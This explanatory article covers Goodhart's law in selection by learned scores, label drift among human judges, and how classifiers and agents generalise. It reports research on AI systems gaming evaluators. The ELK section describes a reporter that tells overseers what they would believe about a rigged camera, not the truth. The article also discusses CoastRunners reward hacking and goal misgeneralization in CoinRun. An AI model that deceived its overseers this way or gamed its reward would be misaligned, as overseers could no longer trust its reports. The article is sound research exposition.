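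*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how this affects selection. In one case, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law and is independent of the goal. Suppose the company acts on every post that scores above 5. A harmless post (G = 0) needs an error above 5 to be selected, and a maximally harmful one (G = 1) needs an error above 4. If errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the harmful post would be about 110 times as likely to be selected. Under a power law in which each doubling makes an error 5.7 times rarer, it is only 1.7 times as likely. If the company raises the threshold to 100, the harmful post's advantage becomes astronomical under normal errors but shrinks to about 2.5% under the power law, because nearly every post above the threshold is there due to a huge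 error, and huge errors are equally likely for harmless and harmful posts.

So as selection gets stricter, the expected harm of the selected posts rises and then falls. Stricter selection helps while the bar is low, because most errors are too small to lift a harmless post over it, but past a certain point it makes the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case in which the error's spread is 1/256 of the goal's, so the score and goal have a correlation above 0.9999 over the whole population. Even then, the expected value of the goal climbs almost to its maximum and then drops steeply toward the level that random selection would give.

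Among the selected posts, a higher score can even indicate less harm. When errors follow a power law, posts that needed a larger error to pass the threshold tend to exceed it by more. With a threshold of 5, the harmless posts above it have an average score of 8.3, and the maximally harmful ones 7.7. A moderator who started with the highest scores would reach the harmless posts first.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when further selection does harm and weak when it is merely useless. From their bounded-goal case they draw a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top half can be counter-productive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume power-law errors and are far too strict for normal errors.

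They also overstate the damage if the goal itself has heavy tails, as when a few posts are vastly more harmful than all the rest. If such posts are more common than errors of the same size, they will make up most of the top scorers, and the score will become more reliable as the cutoff rises. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, both tails are heavy and the error's tail is heavier, but the damage starts only when the cutoff selects around the top one in four million.

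Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value of the selected items returns to the average over all items as selection gets stricter. When the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, that expected value grows without bound. The word "catastrophic" overstates the first result, because selecting high scores can't do worse on average than picking at random as long as the error is independent of the goal.

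A reward model learns from human ratings or comparisons to score another model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues also ran two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text each, and one of them on 16,000 passages written by a language model. Two of the three sets of scores looked roughly normal, and the third was ambiguous. That suggests light-tailed errors, though only indirectly, since nobody can observe the errors themselves.

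If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, hard selection is safe. Yet experiments with reward models had found that true quality fell as optimisation went on. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails. A text that the model greatly overrates probably gets its extra score from features people dislike.

### Errors that depend on the item

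Once the error can depend on the goal, heavy tails are no longer necessary for trouble. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Let harm be normal with a standard deviation of 1. For middling posts, with a harm between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other posts the classifier makes no error at all. At every level of harm the average error is zero. A score above 8 could in principle come from a post whose harm really is above 8, but fewer than one post in a quadrillion is like that. About one post in 27,000 is a middling one with an error big enough to reach 8. So the posts above 8 are practically all middling, with an average harm of about 0.5, and no bar however high will bring the average above 1. (The footnote gives the limit as 0. It is 1, because the middling posts that need the smallest error are those at the upper edge, but the moral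 is the same.)

Choosing by a learned score can also do worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. Selecting harder for a high score then drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. The company could test its classifier separately on good, middling and terrible replies and find the same average error and variance in each group, yet its search could still pick the terrible ones.

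Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to fall on items with little goal value. As the selection threshold rises, the expected goal value of the selected items goes to zero, and it does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. The weight of the tail is therefore not a reliable warning sign when the errors depend on the item.

One source of such errors is that people react to what a system shows them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards what they have already seen. In the simulation, past exposure weighed as much as the user's own taste after five items, but the measure used to choose the program was calculated as if this took 50. Over 100,000 candidate programs, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the candidate with the highest measure achieved a satisfaction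 of 986, while the best candidate would have achieved 56,539. This is a toy model, and the researchers don't offer it as proof that real recommenders behave this way. It does show that a measure with one wrong number about people can be roughly right for most candidates and still lead to a very bad choice.

### Replies that judges would reject on sight

The discussion so far treats the error as a random number attached to each item. The earlier example of the program that drafts replies shows where errors come from when the score is a learned copy of human verdicts. The program's search can end on three kinds of bad reply, which need to be handled differently.

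The first is a reply that any judge would reject immediately. If you adjust a picture step by step to raise an image classifier's score for "dog", you usually get a swirl of snouts and eyes that nobody would call a dog. The reply program's equivalent might be the phrase "thank you so much" repeated two hundred times. No judge labelled such a reply, and the classifier extended the labels to it wrongly. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are another example.

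At least everyone agrees that these are mistakes. The company can show the reply to its judges, add their label and retrain the classifier. The program will then find another strange reply, and whether this ever stops depends on what the classifier learns from each correction.

### Replies that fool the judge

A second sort of reply fools the judges themselves. For example, a reply might recommend a dangerous dose of a common supplement and cite an invented but convincing study. A judge with thirty seconds per reply marks it "not harmful". The classifier correctly predicts that label, so the company's test shows no error.

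The fullest treatment of this problem is Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks all right, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions that lead to footage that the second model predicts people will approve.

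Some series of actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond. People approve all of them because the footage looks equally good. But a model that correctly predicts the footage from a rigged camera must represent the rigging in some form. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues propose training a "reporter", an extra component that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it only on simple situations, in which people are sure of the answer.

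Two very different reporters would fit the training labels equally well. The direct translator converts the prediction model's representation of events into human terms and reports what is true. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The person's belief is always correct in the training situations, so the two reporters give identical answers. Their answers differ only when someone swaps the diamond and the camera image stays the same. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

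Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If a judge gets even one training case wrong, the simulator fits the data better than the translator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake. A company that picks whichever model agrees best with its judges would then pick the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues try several kinds of better labels as a remedy. One kind comes from a trusted person who operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other people, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer fails in training. A reporter that imitates an ideally thorough human, who checks all hundred, passes, but it then misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors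 that no human knows.

Having AI assistants teach the humans more science before they supply the labels doesn't solve the problem, because the reporter could still learn to imitate the better-informed humans. It would fail only where the prediction model has learned something that they have not, but nothing guarantees that human science, even with help, keeps pace with what a network learns in training. However carefully people look, the labels record what they believed, and a model of those beliefs fits the labels perfectly.

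In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways round this and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, one family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction model's internal state, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could vary its answers without making them true, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that a human would find compatible with the footage.

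These are worst-case arguments. The Center rejects a method if it can describe one coherent situation in which the method fails, and the 2021 report acknowledges that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The translator might well be easier to learn, since the prediction model has already inferred what happened, while the simulator also has to model a human. The argument does show that the labels don't distinguish the two reporters, so which one is learned depends on the learner's inductive bias, as with the eight categories that fit five labels.

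### Replies that nobody can judge

In the vault example, there is a fact about where the diamond is. A third sort of reply has no such fact to settle whether it is harmless. Suppose a newcomer asks whether to let software imitate her late father, and the program finds a long, subtle answer that the classifier scores as entirely harmless. The company's judges disagree about it. Thoughtful people with similar values reach different verdicts, and the same person's verdict changes if the question comes with a different example.

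A search is unlikely to find such a reply by chance, but is more likely to find one after the company has patched the first two problems. Each patch removes replies that people can recognise as bad, either at once or on investigation, and the replies left at the top of the ranking include those that people can't assess.

At that point judges tend to rely on where a reply came from. They might accept the answer about the father from a bereavement counsellor they trust, and distrust the same words from a program that tried ten thousand versions to get a low harm score. That's reasonable, but they are judging the source rather than the reply. The formula M = G + N doesn't help either, because it assumes that every item has a definite G from which the score can deviate.

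### Does the score only have to be close?

There is a simple argument that these worries about imperfect proxies go too far. Suppose the score is within 0.05 of the true value for every item. Call the item with the highest score A and the item with the highest true value B. A's true value is at most 0.05 below its score, A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's score is at most 0.05 below B's true value. So A is at most 0.1 worse than B, however many items the company searches. An error that is small on every item therefore does little harm, and Goodhart's law is a serious problem only if the proxy is badly off on some items.

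The argument is correct. It applies even to the three kinds of reply at the start, where the score is off by up to 0.28, so the loss can be at most 0.56. The actual loss, from choosing soothing bad advice over a careful answer, is 0.5. The argument also shows that the problem is generalisation rather than approximation. A rough score is safe to search with if it is roughly right on every item, but an extremely accurate score isn't safe if it is badly wrong on some unfamiliar items.

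The company would have difficulty finding out which it has. Even a perfect result on its 5,000 held-out posts would only show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier errs on fewer than about six in 10,000 posts of the same kind. The argument depends on a limit on the largest error over everything the program could write, which no random sample can provide.

It also matters whether the score is meant to be close to the judges' verdict or to the intended concept. With the invented study, the score matches the verdict exactly but is far from the concept, because the verdict was wrong. A classifier that perfectly predicted the judges' verdicts on new answers would meet the condition as stated without doing what the company needs. For the answer about the late father, there may not yet be a correct verdict for the score to match.

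A flawed score may do no damage when the search can reach only a limited range of items. A program that maximises its points in the Atari game Breakout becomes very good at Breakout, even though points aren't quite the same as skill, because the game has no way to score highly while playing badly. But when OpenAI trained a program in the same way on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, it learned to drive in circles through the same three bonus targets, crashing and on fire, and never finished the race. The company could likewise limit its program to familiar kinds of reply, and proposals such as quantilizers go further by picking at random among the better-scoring familiar options. The drawback is that the program will also pass over unusual replies that are better.

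## Experiments on people whose labels shift

The label drift that took the company's judges six months can happen in a single sitting, even with something as simple as coloured dots.

### Blue dots that became rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged in small steps from very purple to very blue, and the researchers counted the bluer half of the range as blue. For one group of students, about half of the dots were blue throughout. For the other group, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell in steps over the next 150, and stayed at 6% for the last 650.

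The first group labelled dots the same way at the end as at the start. The second group began calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly ones from the middle of the range. This is called prevalence-induced concept change, in which judges widen a category as its clear instances become rare.

The analysis covered only 21 students, but each gave 1,000 answers, and the researchers repeated the experiment in several forms. The effect persisted when they warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when they cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in a single step. It also persisted when they asked students to label a dot the same way if they saw it again, and promised some of them a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. When they raised the share from 6% to 50%, students narrowed the category instead.

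Two further experiments used harder concepts. In one, students saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. In the other, students played a member of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. A third of the proposals were unethical at first, according to ratings the researchers had collected online, and about 4% were by the end. As unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, including a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. Of the seven experiments, this one is most like the work of the company's judges, who also read short texts and have no physical scale to check them against.

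The table gives the size of the effect in each experiment. The coefficients come from a logistic regression that models the odds that a student says yes. Students' answers depended on the item, and the strength of this dependence could change over the session. Each coefficient measures how much that change differed from the change in the group whose mix stayed the same, so zero would mean no difference.

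| What changed | People analysed | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots fall from 50% to 6% | 21 | 12.5 | 8.9 to 16.1 |
| The same, after a warning | 39 | 21.7 | 17.8 to 25.8 |
| The same, with no request for consistency | 91 across these three rows and a stable group | 22.0 | 18.4 to 25.5 |
| The same, with a request for consistency | | 27.8 | 23.7 to 31.9 |
| The same, with the request and a possible bonus | | 15.3 | 12.1 to 18.4 |
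| Blue dots fall gradually | 37 across these two rows and a stable group | 15.9 | 11.6 to 20.4 |
| Blue dots fall suddenly | | 15.3 | 11.0 to 19.5 |
| Blue dots rise from 6% to 50% | 22 | −8.1 | −12.3 to −4.1 |
| Threatening faces fall from 50% to 6% | 48 | 4.8 | 3.1 to 6.5 |
| Unethical proposals fall from 33% to 4% | 84 | 5.1 | 3.1 to 7.1 |

The bonus cut the coefficient by about 30%, even though only five people could win it, so a stronger incentive might reduce it further. People asked to be consistent without a bonus showed a larger effect than people who weren't asked, for no obvious reason. The coefficients are not percentages of dots, and those for faces and proposals use different scales, so the table can't show that ethical concepts shift less than colours.

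The experiments also do not establish which labels were mistaken. Levari and colleagues note that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer. A student who was unusually strict at the start may have ended up closer to what most people call blue.

### Tracking answers or tracking errors

Earlier research on rare targets had found the opposite effect. When researchers cut the share of simulated airport X-rays that contained a gun or knife from 50% to 2%, people missed many more of the weapons. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people find out if each answer was right.

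They tested 60 people online and analysed 51. Each person completed two rounds of labelling 600 dots. In each round, half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the rest were. In one round, the computer told people after every dot whether their label was correct, using the midpoint of the colour range as the boundary. People widened "blue" once blue dots became rare if they got no feedback, as the Harvard students had. When they did get feedback, they narrowed the category and sometimes called even the bluest dots not blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in how blue a dot had to be for them to call it blue.

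An example with the company's judges shows why the two groups might move in opposite directions. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of harmful posts and 10% of harmless ones. In a batch of 200 posts, 100 of them harmful, she flags 90 harmful posts and 10 harmless ones, for a total of 100 flags and 20 mistakes. In a later batch of 200, only 20 are harmful. With the same standard, she flags 18 harmful posts and 18 harmless ones, for a total of 36 flags and again 20 mistakes.

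If nobody tells her which answers were wrong, she can notice only that her flags have dropped from 100 to 36. She may suspect that she has become too lenient and start flagging more of the doubtful posts. If she gets feedback, she learns that 18 of her 20 mistakes were harmless posts she had flagged, so she starts letting more of the doubtful ones through. Lyu and colleagues propose this explanation but did not measure what people were tracking.

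When harmful posts are rare, a doubtful post is more likely to be harmless, so a judge who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should require stronger evidence before flagging it. But the same post still gets different labels at different times. With feedback, the labels still drifted, but in the opposite direction, which may be bad for the company if missing a threat is worse than flagging a joke.

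The order of the rounds also mattered. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people and shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. People who had the round with feedback first did not widen the category in the later round without feedback. They seemed to keep the strict standard they had just learned. This suggests that people widen a category partly because they don't realise how rare it has become, though a warning in words had not been enough for the Harvard students.

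Moderators rarely get this kind of feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity cards, points out that human screeners would be unnecessary if anyone knew the right answer to every case.

### Judging an item by its rank

Range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, offers another explanation. It holds that people judge an item by its position among the items they have been seeing. The item's range value, R, is how far it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Its frequency value, F, is the share of them that it exceeds. The judgement is a weighted average of the two, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

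J = w · R + (1 − w) · F.

In a simple example, colours run from 0 (most purple) to 1 (most blue), the two parts of J have equal weight, and a person answers "blue" whenever J is above 0.5. A slightly purple dot at 0.45 has a range value of 0.45. If the colours are evenly spread, it is also bluer than 45% of the dots, so J is 0.45 and the person answers "not blue". When 94% of the dots come from the purple half, the same dot is bluer than about 85% of them, so J rises to 0.65 and the person answers "blue". The boundary has moved from 0.5 to about 0.35, although the person is still using the same formula.

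If the theory is right, adding some extremely blue dots should weaken the effect, because they lower the range value of every other dot. Stretching the top of the scale from 1 to 2 would lower J for this dot from 0.65 to 0.54. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) describe a 2022 study in which Levari reduced or removed the effect by stretching the range of the rare category.

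This theory also applies when people have no yes-or-no answers to keep track of. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, people only rated how similar colours were, and the perceived similarities changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. Some of the shift may therefore happen before a judge chooses a label, which would help explain why instructions have so little effect.

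Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal, because researchers have found it in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. But the exception seems narrower. In the 2024 study they cite, by Devine and colleagues, changing the share of thin bodies did not shift young men's judgements of body size, but changing the share of muscular bodies did. Young men may pay more attention to muscle than to thinness when they judge size. Range–frequency theory describes what happens along a scale, but doesn't predict which scale people will use.

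Albrecht and Spektor also tested a small recurrent network, a model that reads items in order and keeps a short memory of earlier ones. They trained it on 500 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then on 500 more, about 90% of which were below 0.5. Each number's label depended almost entirely on whether the number was above 0.5. On a test set with the same imbalance, the network correctly labelled nearly all items in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. It had narrowed the rare category, whereas people without feedback widen it.

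They conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But the network received the correct label for every training item, while the Harvard students never received any. A fairer comparison is with the people to whom Lyu and colleagues gave feedback, and they narrowed the rare category too. (A network this small also says little about model judges, which have context effects of their own.)

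### From dots to diagnoses

Later experiments with more realistic material have found weaker or mixed effects. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people counted more symptoms as mental illness when clear symptoms became less common, but the effects were small. In *Hip fracture or not?*, non-experts reading X-rays were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.04).

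*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments that resemble professional work. When people judged skin lesions without feedback, they widened the category only slightly. When people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the usual narrowing but did not reliably widen the category. The blood-cell result held for both experts and novices. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners who received no feedback showed no shift in either direction.

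The widening is well established for people who judge single items along one scale without feedback, but much less so for people who search a complicated image or have been trained in what to look for. The company's judges resemble both groups, since they see one post after another and rarely learn whether they were right, but also have a written policy and some training. The company can't use the coefficients for dots to predict how far these judges will shift, and would have to measure that by giving them old posts to label again.

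### What a wider category does to the figures

Suppose that in January the judges see 300 clear violations and 100 borderline posts. They flag all the clear violations and 30% of the borderline posts, which makes 330 flags. By July the company has suspended its worst users, and the judges see only 60 clear violations and another 100 borderline posts of the same kind. They still flag all the clear violations but now flag 60% of the borderline posts, which makes 120 flags. Clear violations have fallen by 80%, but flags have fallen by only 64%.

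The wider category explains only part of that difference. If the judges had kept to their January standard, they would have flagged 90 posts, a fall of 73%, because the number of borderline posts didn't change. The remaining nine percentage points come from label drift. Any estimate of how common harmful posts are would contain the same error if it relied on these judges.

The effect on the training set is larger. Borderline posts rose from 9% of flagged posts in January to half in July. If the company trains a new classifier on the July labels, a quarter of its examples of harm will be posts that the judges would have allowed in January.

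### Standards that form during grading

The Harvard students had presumably learned what "blue" meant long before the experiment, but people judging more complicated items may still be working out what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who build products with language models. A model had listed the people, companies and other entities named in each of 100 tweets. The practitioners wrote criteria for a good list and graded some of the lists as good or bad, while a program turned the criteria into automatic checks.

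The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they could not complete the criteria until they had graded some. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two practitioners at first failed any list in which some entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, a kind of label drift in which judging items changes the standards people apply.

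Unlike the students with the dots, these practitioners knew that their standards were changing, and several went back to correct earlier grades. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades. An audit of repeated items would have counted those labels as consistent, although the practitioner didn't believe them.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the model's outputs. A new version of the model could make the criteria change again. One participant said that people "know a bad output when they see it", which the researchers compare to Justice Stewart's line about pornography. A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can't establish that criteria never settle, but it shows that a first draft written before anyone has seen an output is likely to change.

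Such changes are not necessarily improvements. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for judging answers to questions about diet or algebra. They wrote one set after reading only the question, then revised or added to it after reading three answers from language models.

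The dietitians wrote some of the later criteria in response to faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Other criteria turned a feature of an answer into a requirement. One answer began by stating that a product was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should give this verdict right away. After reading the answers, the dietitians also wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about whether an answer was understandable, having written none before.

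Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real criteria drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They recommend having experts write criteria before they see any outputs. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who worked on a question read the same three answers. The participants' criteria became more alike, but they could have discovered the same requirements or copied the same features from those answers. An experiment could help separate the explanations by giving two groups different answers to the same question. If the groups still arrived at similar criteria, they would probably have learned something about good answers in general, while overfitting would be more likely if each group's criteria resembled the answers it had read.

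### Asking about a fact or about a rule

The company can also get different labels by changing the question, even if its judges stay the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote simple codes for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person found any of the three. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under each question.

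Asking about features produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different labels to 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Telling the first group what kind of setting the features were for did not close the gap.

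Some of the gap may arise because errors on individual features add up. If a person has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting each of three absent features, there is a 14% chance of at least one false report, which is enough to count as a violation. But people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which accumulated errors don't explain. They may not have bothered to list every feature once they had found one good reason. Balagopalan and colleagues think that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation can hurt someone in a way that an inaccurate description doesn't.

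Classifiers trained on the feature labels also predicted more violations than people reported when they judged the rule directly. This reduced the classifiers' accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

If the company asks "Does this post contain an insult?" and deletes every post that gets a yes, it may therefore enforce a harsher rule than its own judges would. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to apply a rule should learn from judgements about whether posts break that rule. That seems right for deletion. If the company only wants to know how common insults are, it is better to ask whether a post contains one, and leniency towards the post's author would be an error.

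### When a changed label is a mistake

Whether a shift is an error depends first on whether the concept is supposed to be relative. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who accepts speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce. This is sensible because the shopper wants the best fruit available, but a radiologist who starts to find tumours in healthy tissue because tumours have become rare is making a mistake. "Harmful" could work either way. The judges' standard ought to move with the mix of posts if their task is to pick the worst 50 each day for a closer look, but it ought to stay fixed if a label leads to a suspension.

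Even when the concept is meant to stay fixed, a new label can be better than the old one. Suppose a judge flags the post about the five-day fast in July because she has learned that several readers ended up in hospital after following such advice. Her reason concerns the post and its effects, so it applies equally to the copy she passed in January, and the company should correct that label. If she flags it because it was the most alarming post in a quiet week, the company should keep the January label.

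The judge may not know which of these happened, and she can probably think of a reason either way. The company could give her written reason to other judges, who would label the post in a batch with January's mix of clear and borderline cases. A second group would label the same batch without the reason. If only the group with the reason flags the post, the information made the difference. If neither group does, the quiet week is the likelier cause.

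A reason for changing a labelling standard has to suit what the labels are for, even if it persuades everyone. The practitioners who decided that only most entities had to be proper nouns may have realised that a few stray words do no harm in their product. But if the lists were going into a database of company names, the practitioners would have lowered their standard to match the model's mistakes.

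## Experiments on which rule a classifier learns

Even if the judges were perfectly consistent, the company's labels would fit many rules, and counting those rules doesn't show which one a network will learn. Researchers study this by training a model on examples that fit two rules, then testing it on items where the rules give different answers. The interpretation depends on whether the training examples contained any evidence that distinguished the rules. A model that learns the wrong rule despite such evidence has failed to use it, but when there was none, the rule the model learns is a measure of its inductive bias.

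### Tanks and huskies

The most famous example, the army's tank detector that learned to recognise cloudy weather, probably never existed. In the usual version, the network does well on held-out photographs but fails on a new set. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects written versions from 1992 onwards and finds no original source for any of them. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network detects clouds, shadows, the time of day or differences in how the film was developed. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book that year without calling it one.

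The story may have grown out of a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and had stood up to suggest that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* tentatively links the talk to a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose method seems to have removed overall brightness from the pictures first. If that link is right, the real system behind the story probably couldn't have relied on overall brightness to detect tanks.

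For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so nothing in the photographs could separate "wolf" from "snow". On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

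The experiment tested how people judged the classifier. The researchers showed them ten of its answers, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. More than a third trusted the classifier, and slightly under half mentioned snow as a possible clue. Once they saw which parts of the pictures had driven the answers, almost all of them identified the snow. The experiment is good evidence that people can overlook a bad rule, but it didn't measure how often classifiers learn one by accident.

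*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that such accidents are real but less serious than the story suggests. Modern image classifiers are usually trained first on many kinds of object, and measuring brightness is useless for identifying most of them. The essay also cites a 2011 test in which a classifier trained to find cars in one collection of photographs scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. The drop was large, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars as well as about the first collection.

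### Equally accurate models that disagree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for accidents of training in ordinary, carefully built systems. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. The copies had the same design and data and differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's initial settings.

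On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do better on the altered ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks, however accurate, can determine only this difference. A rate of 0.2 per day, for example, fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 as well as it fits β = 0.7 with D = 2. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak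 under the first pair, but less than 5% under the second.

An underspecified procedure differs from one whose data favour the wrong rule. In one skin-cancer data set, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. A classifier that relies on the ink is more accurate on held-out pictures from that set, so every well-trained copy should learn to use it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation between copies as the sign of underspecification.

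By that standard, the pixelated pictures are weaker evidence than they seem. Accuracy fell from about 76% to about 20% for all 50 copies, and the seed accounts for only a few points of difference between them. Most of the drop comes from causes the copies share, including the loss of information when a picture is pixelated.

The experiments on text are more convincing and closer to the company's problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences about people in various occupations. The wording was enough to identify the right person, but a model could still rely on stereotypes by linking "she" to jobs with more women. The correlation between a model's answers and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Two copies of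 the company's harm classifier could similarly differ in how much they rely on insults.

Sometimes the models divide cleanly between two rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. All the training sentences fit both of two rules, which were to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main clause's auxiliary. For example, both rules turn "The boy can see the girl who is smiling" into "Can the boy see the girl who is smiling?" The rules give different results for "The boy who is smiling can swim." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who smiling can swim?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" All the models were perfect on sentences like the training ones, but on sentences that separated the rules, they formed two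 clusters, one for each rule.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can affect a program that learns to act. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward instead of labels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The program practised on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

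The reward matched what the researchers intended, unlike in the boat race, where the points encouraged driving in circles. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every level, so the program could not learn from the reward which goal was intended.

A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial learning of the goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained program probably also ran into coins by chance, and did so more often only because it was better at staying alive.

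Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. However, the amount of variation needed differs between games. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the program kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

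Two further experiments by Langosco and colleagues distinguish guessing when the evidence fits more than one rule from missing evidence that would settle the question. In the first, they trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not specified whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so neither choice was a mistake, and the 89% measures the program's bias towards colour.

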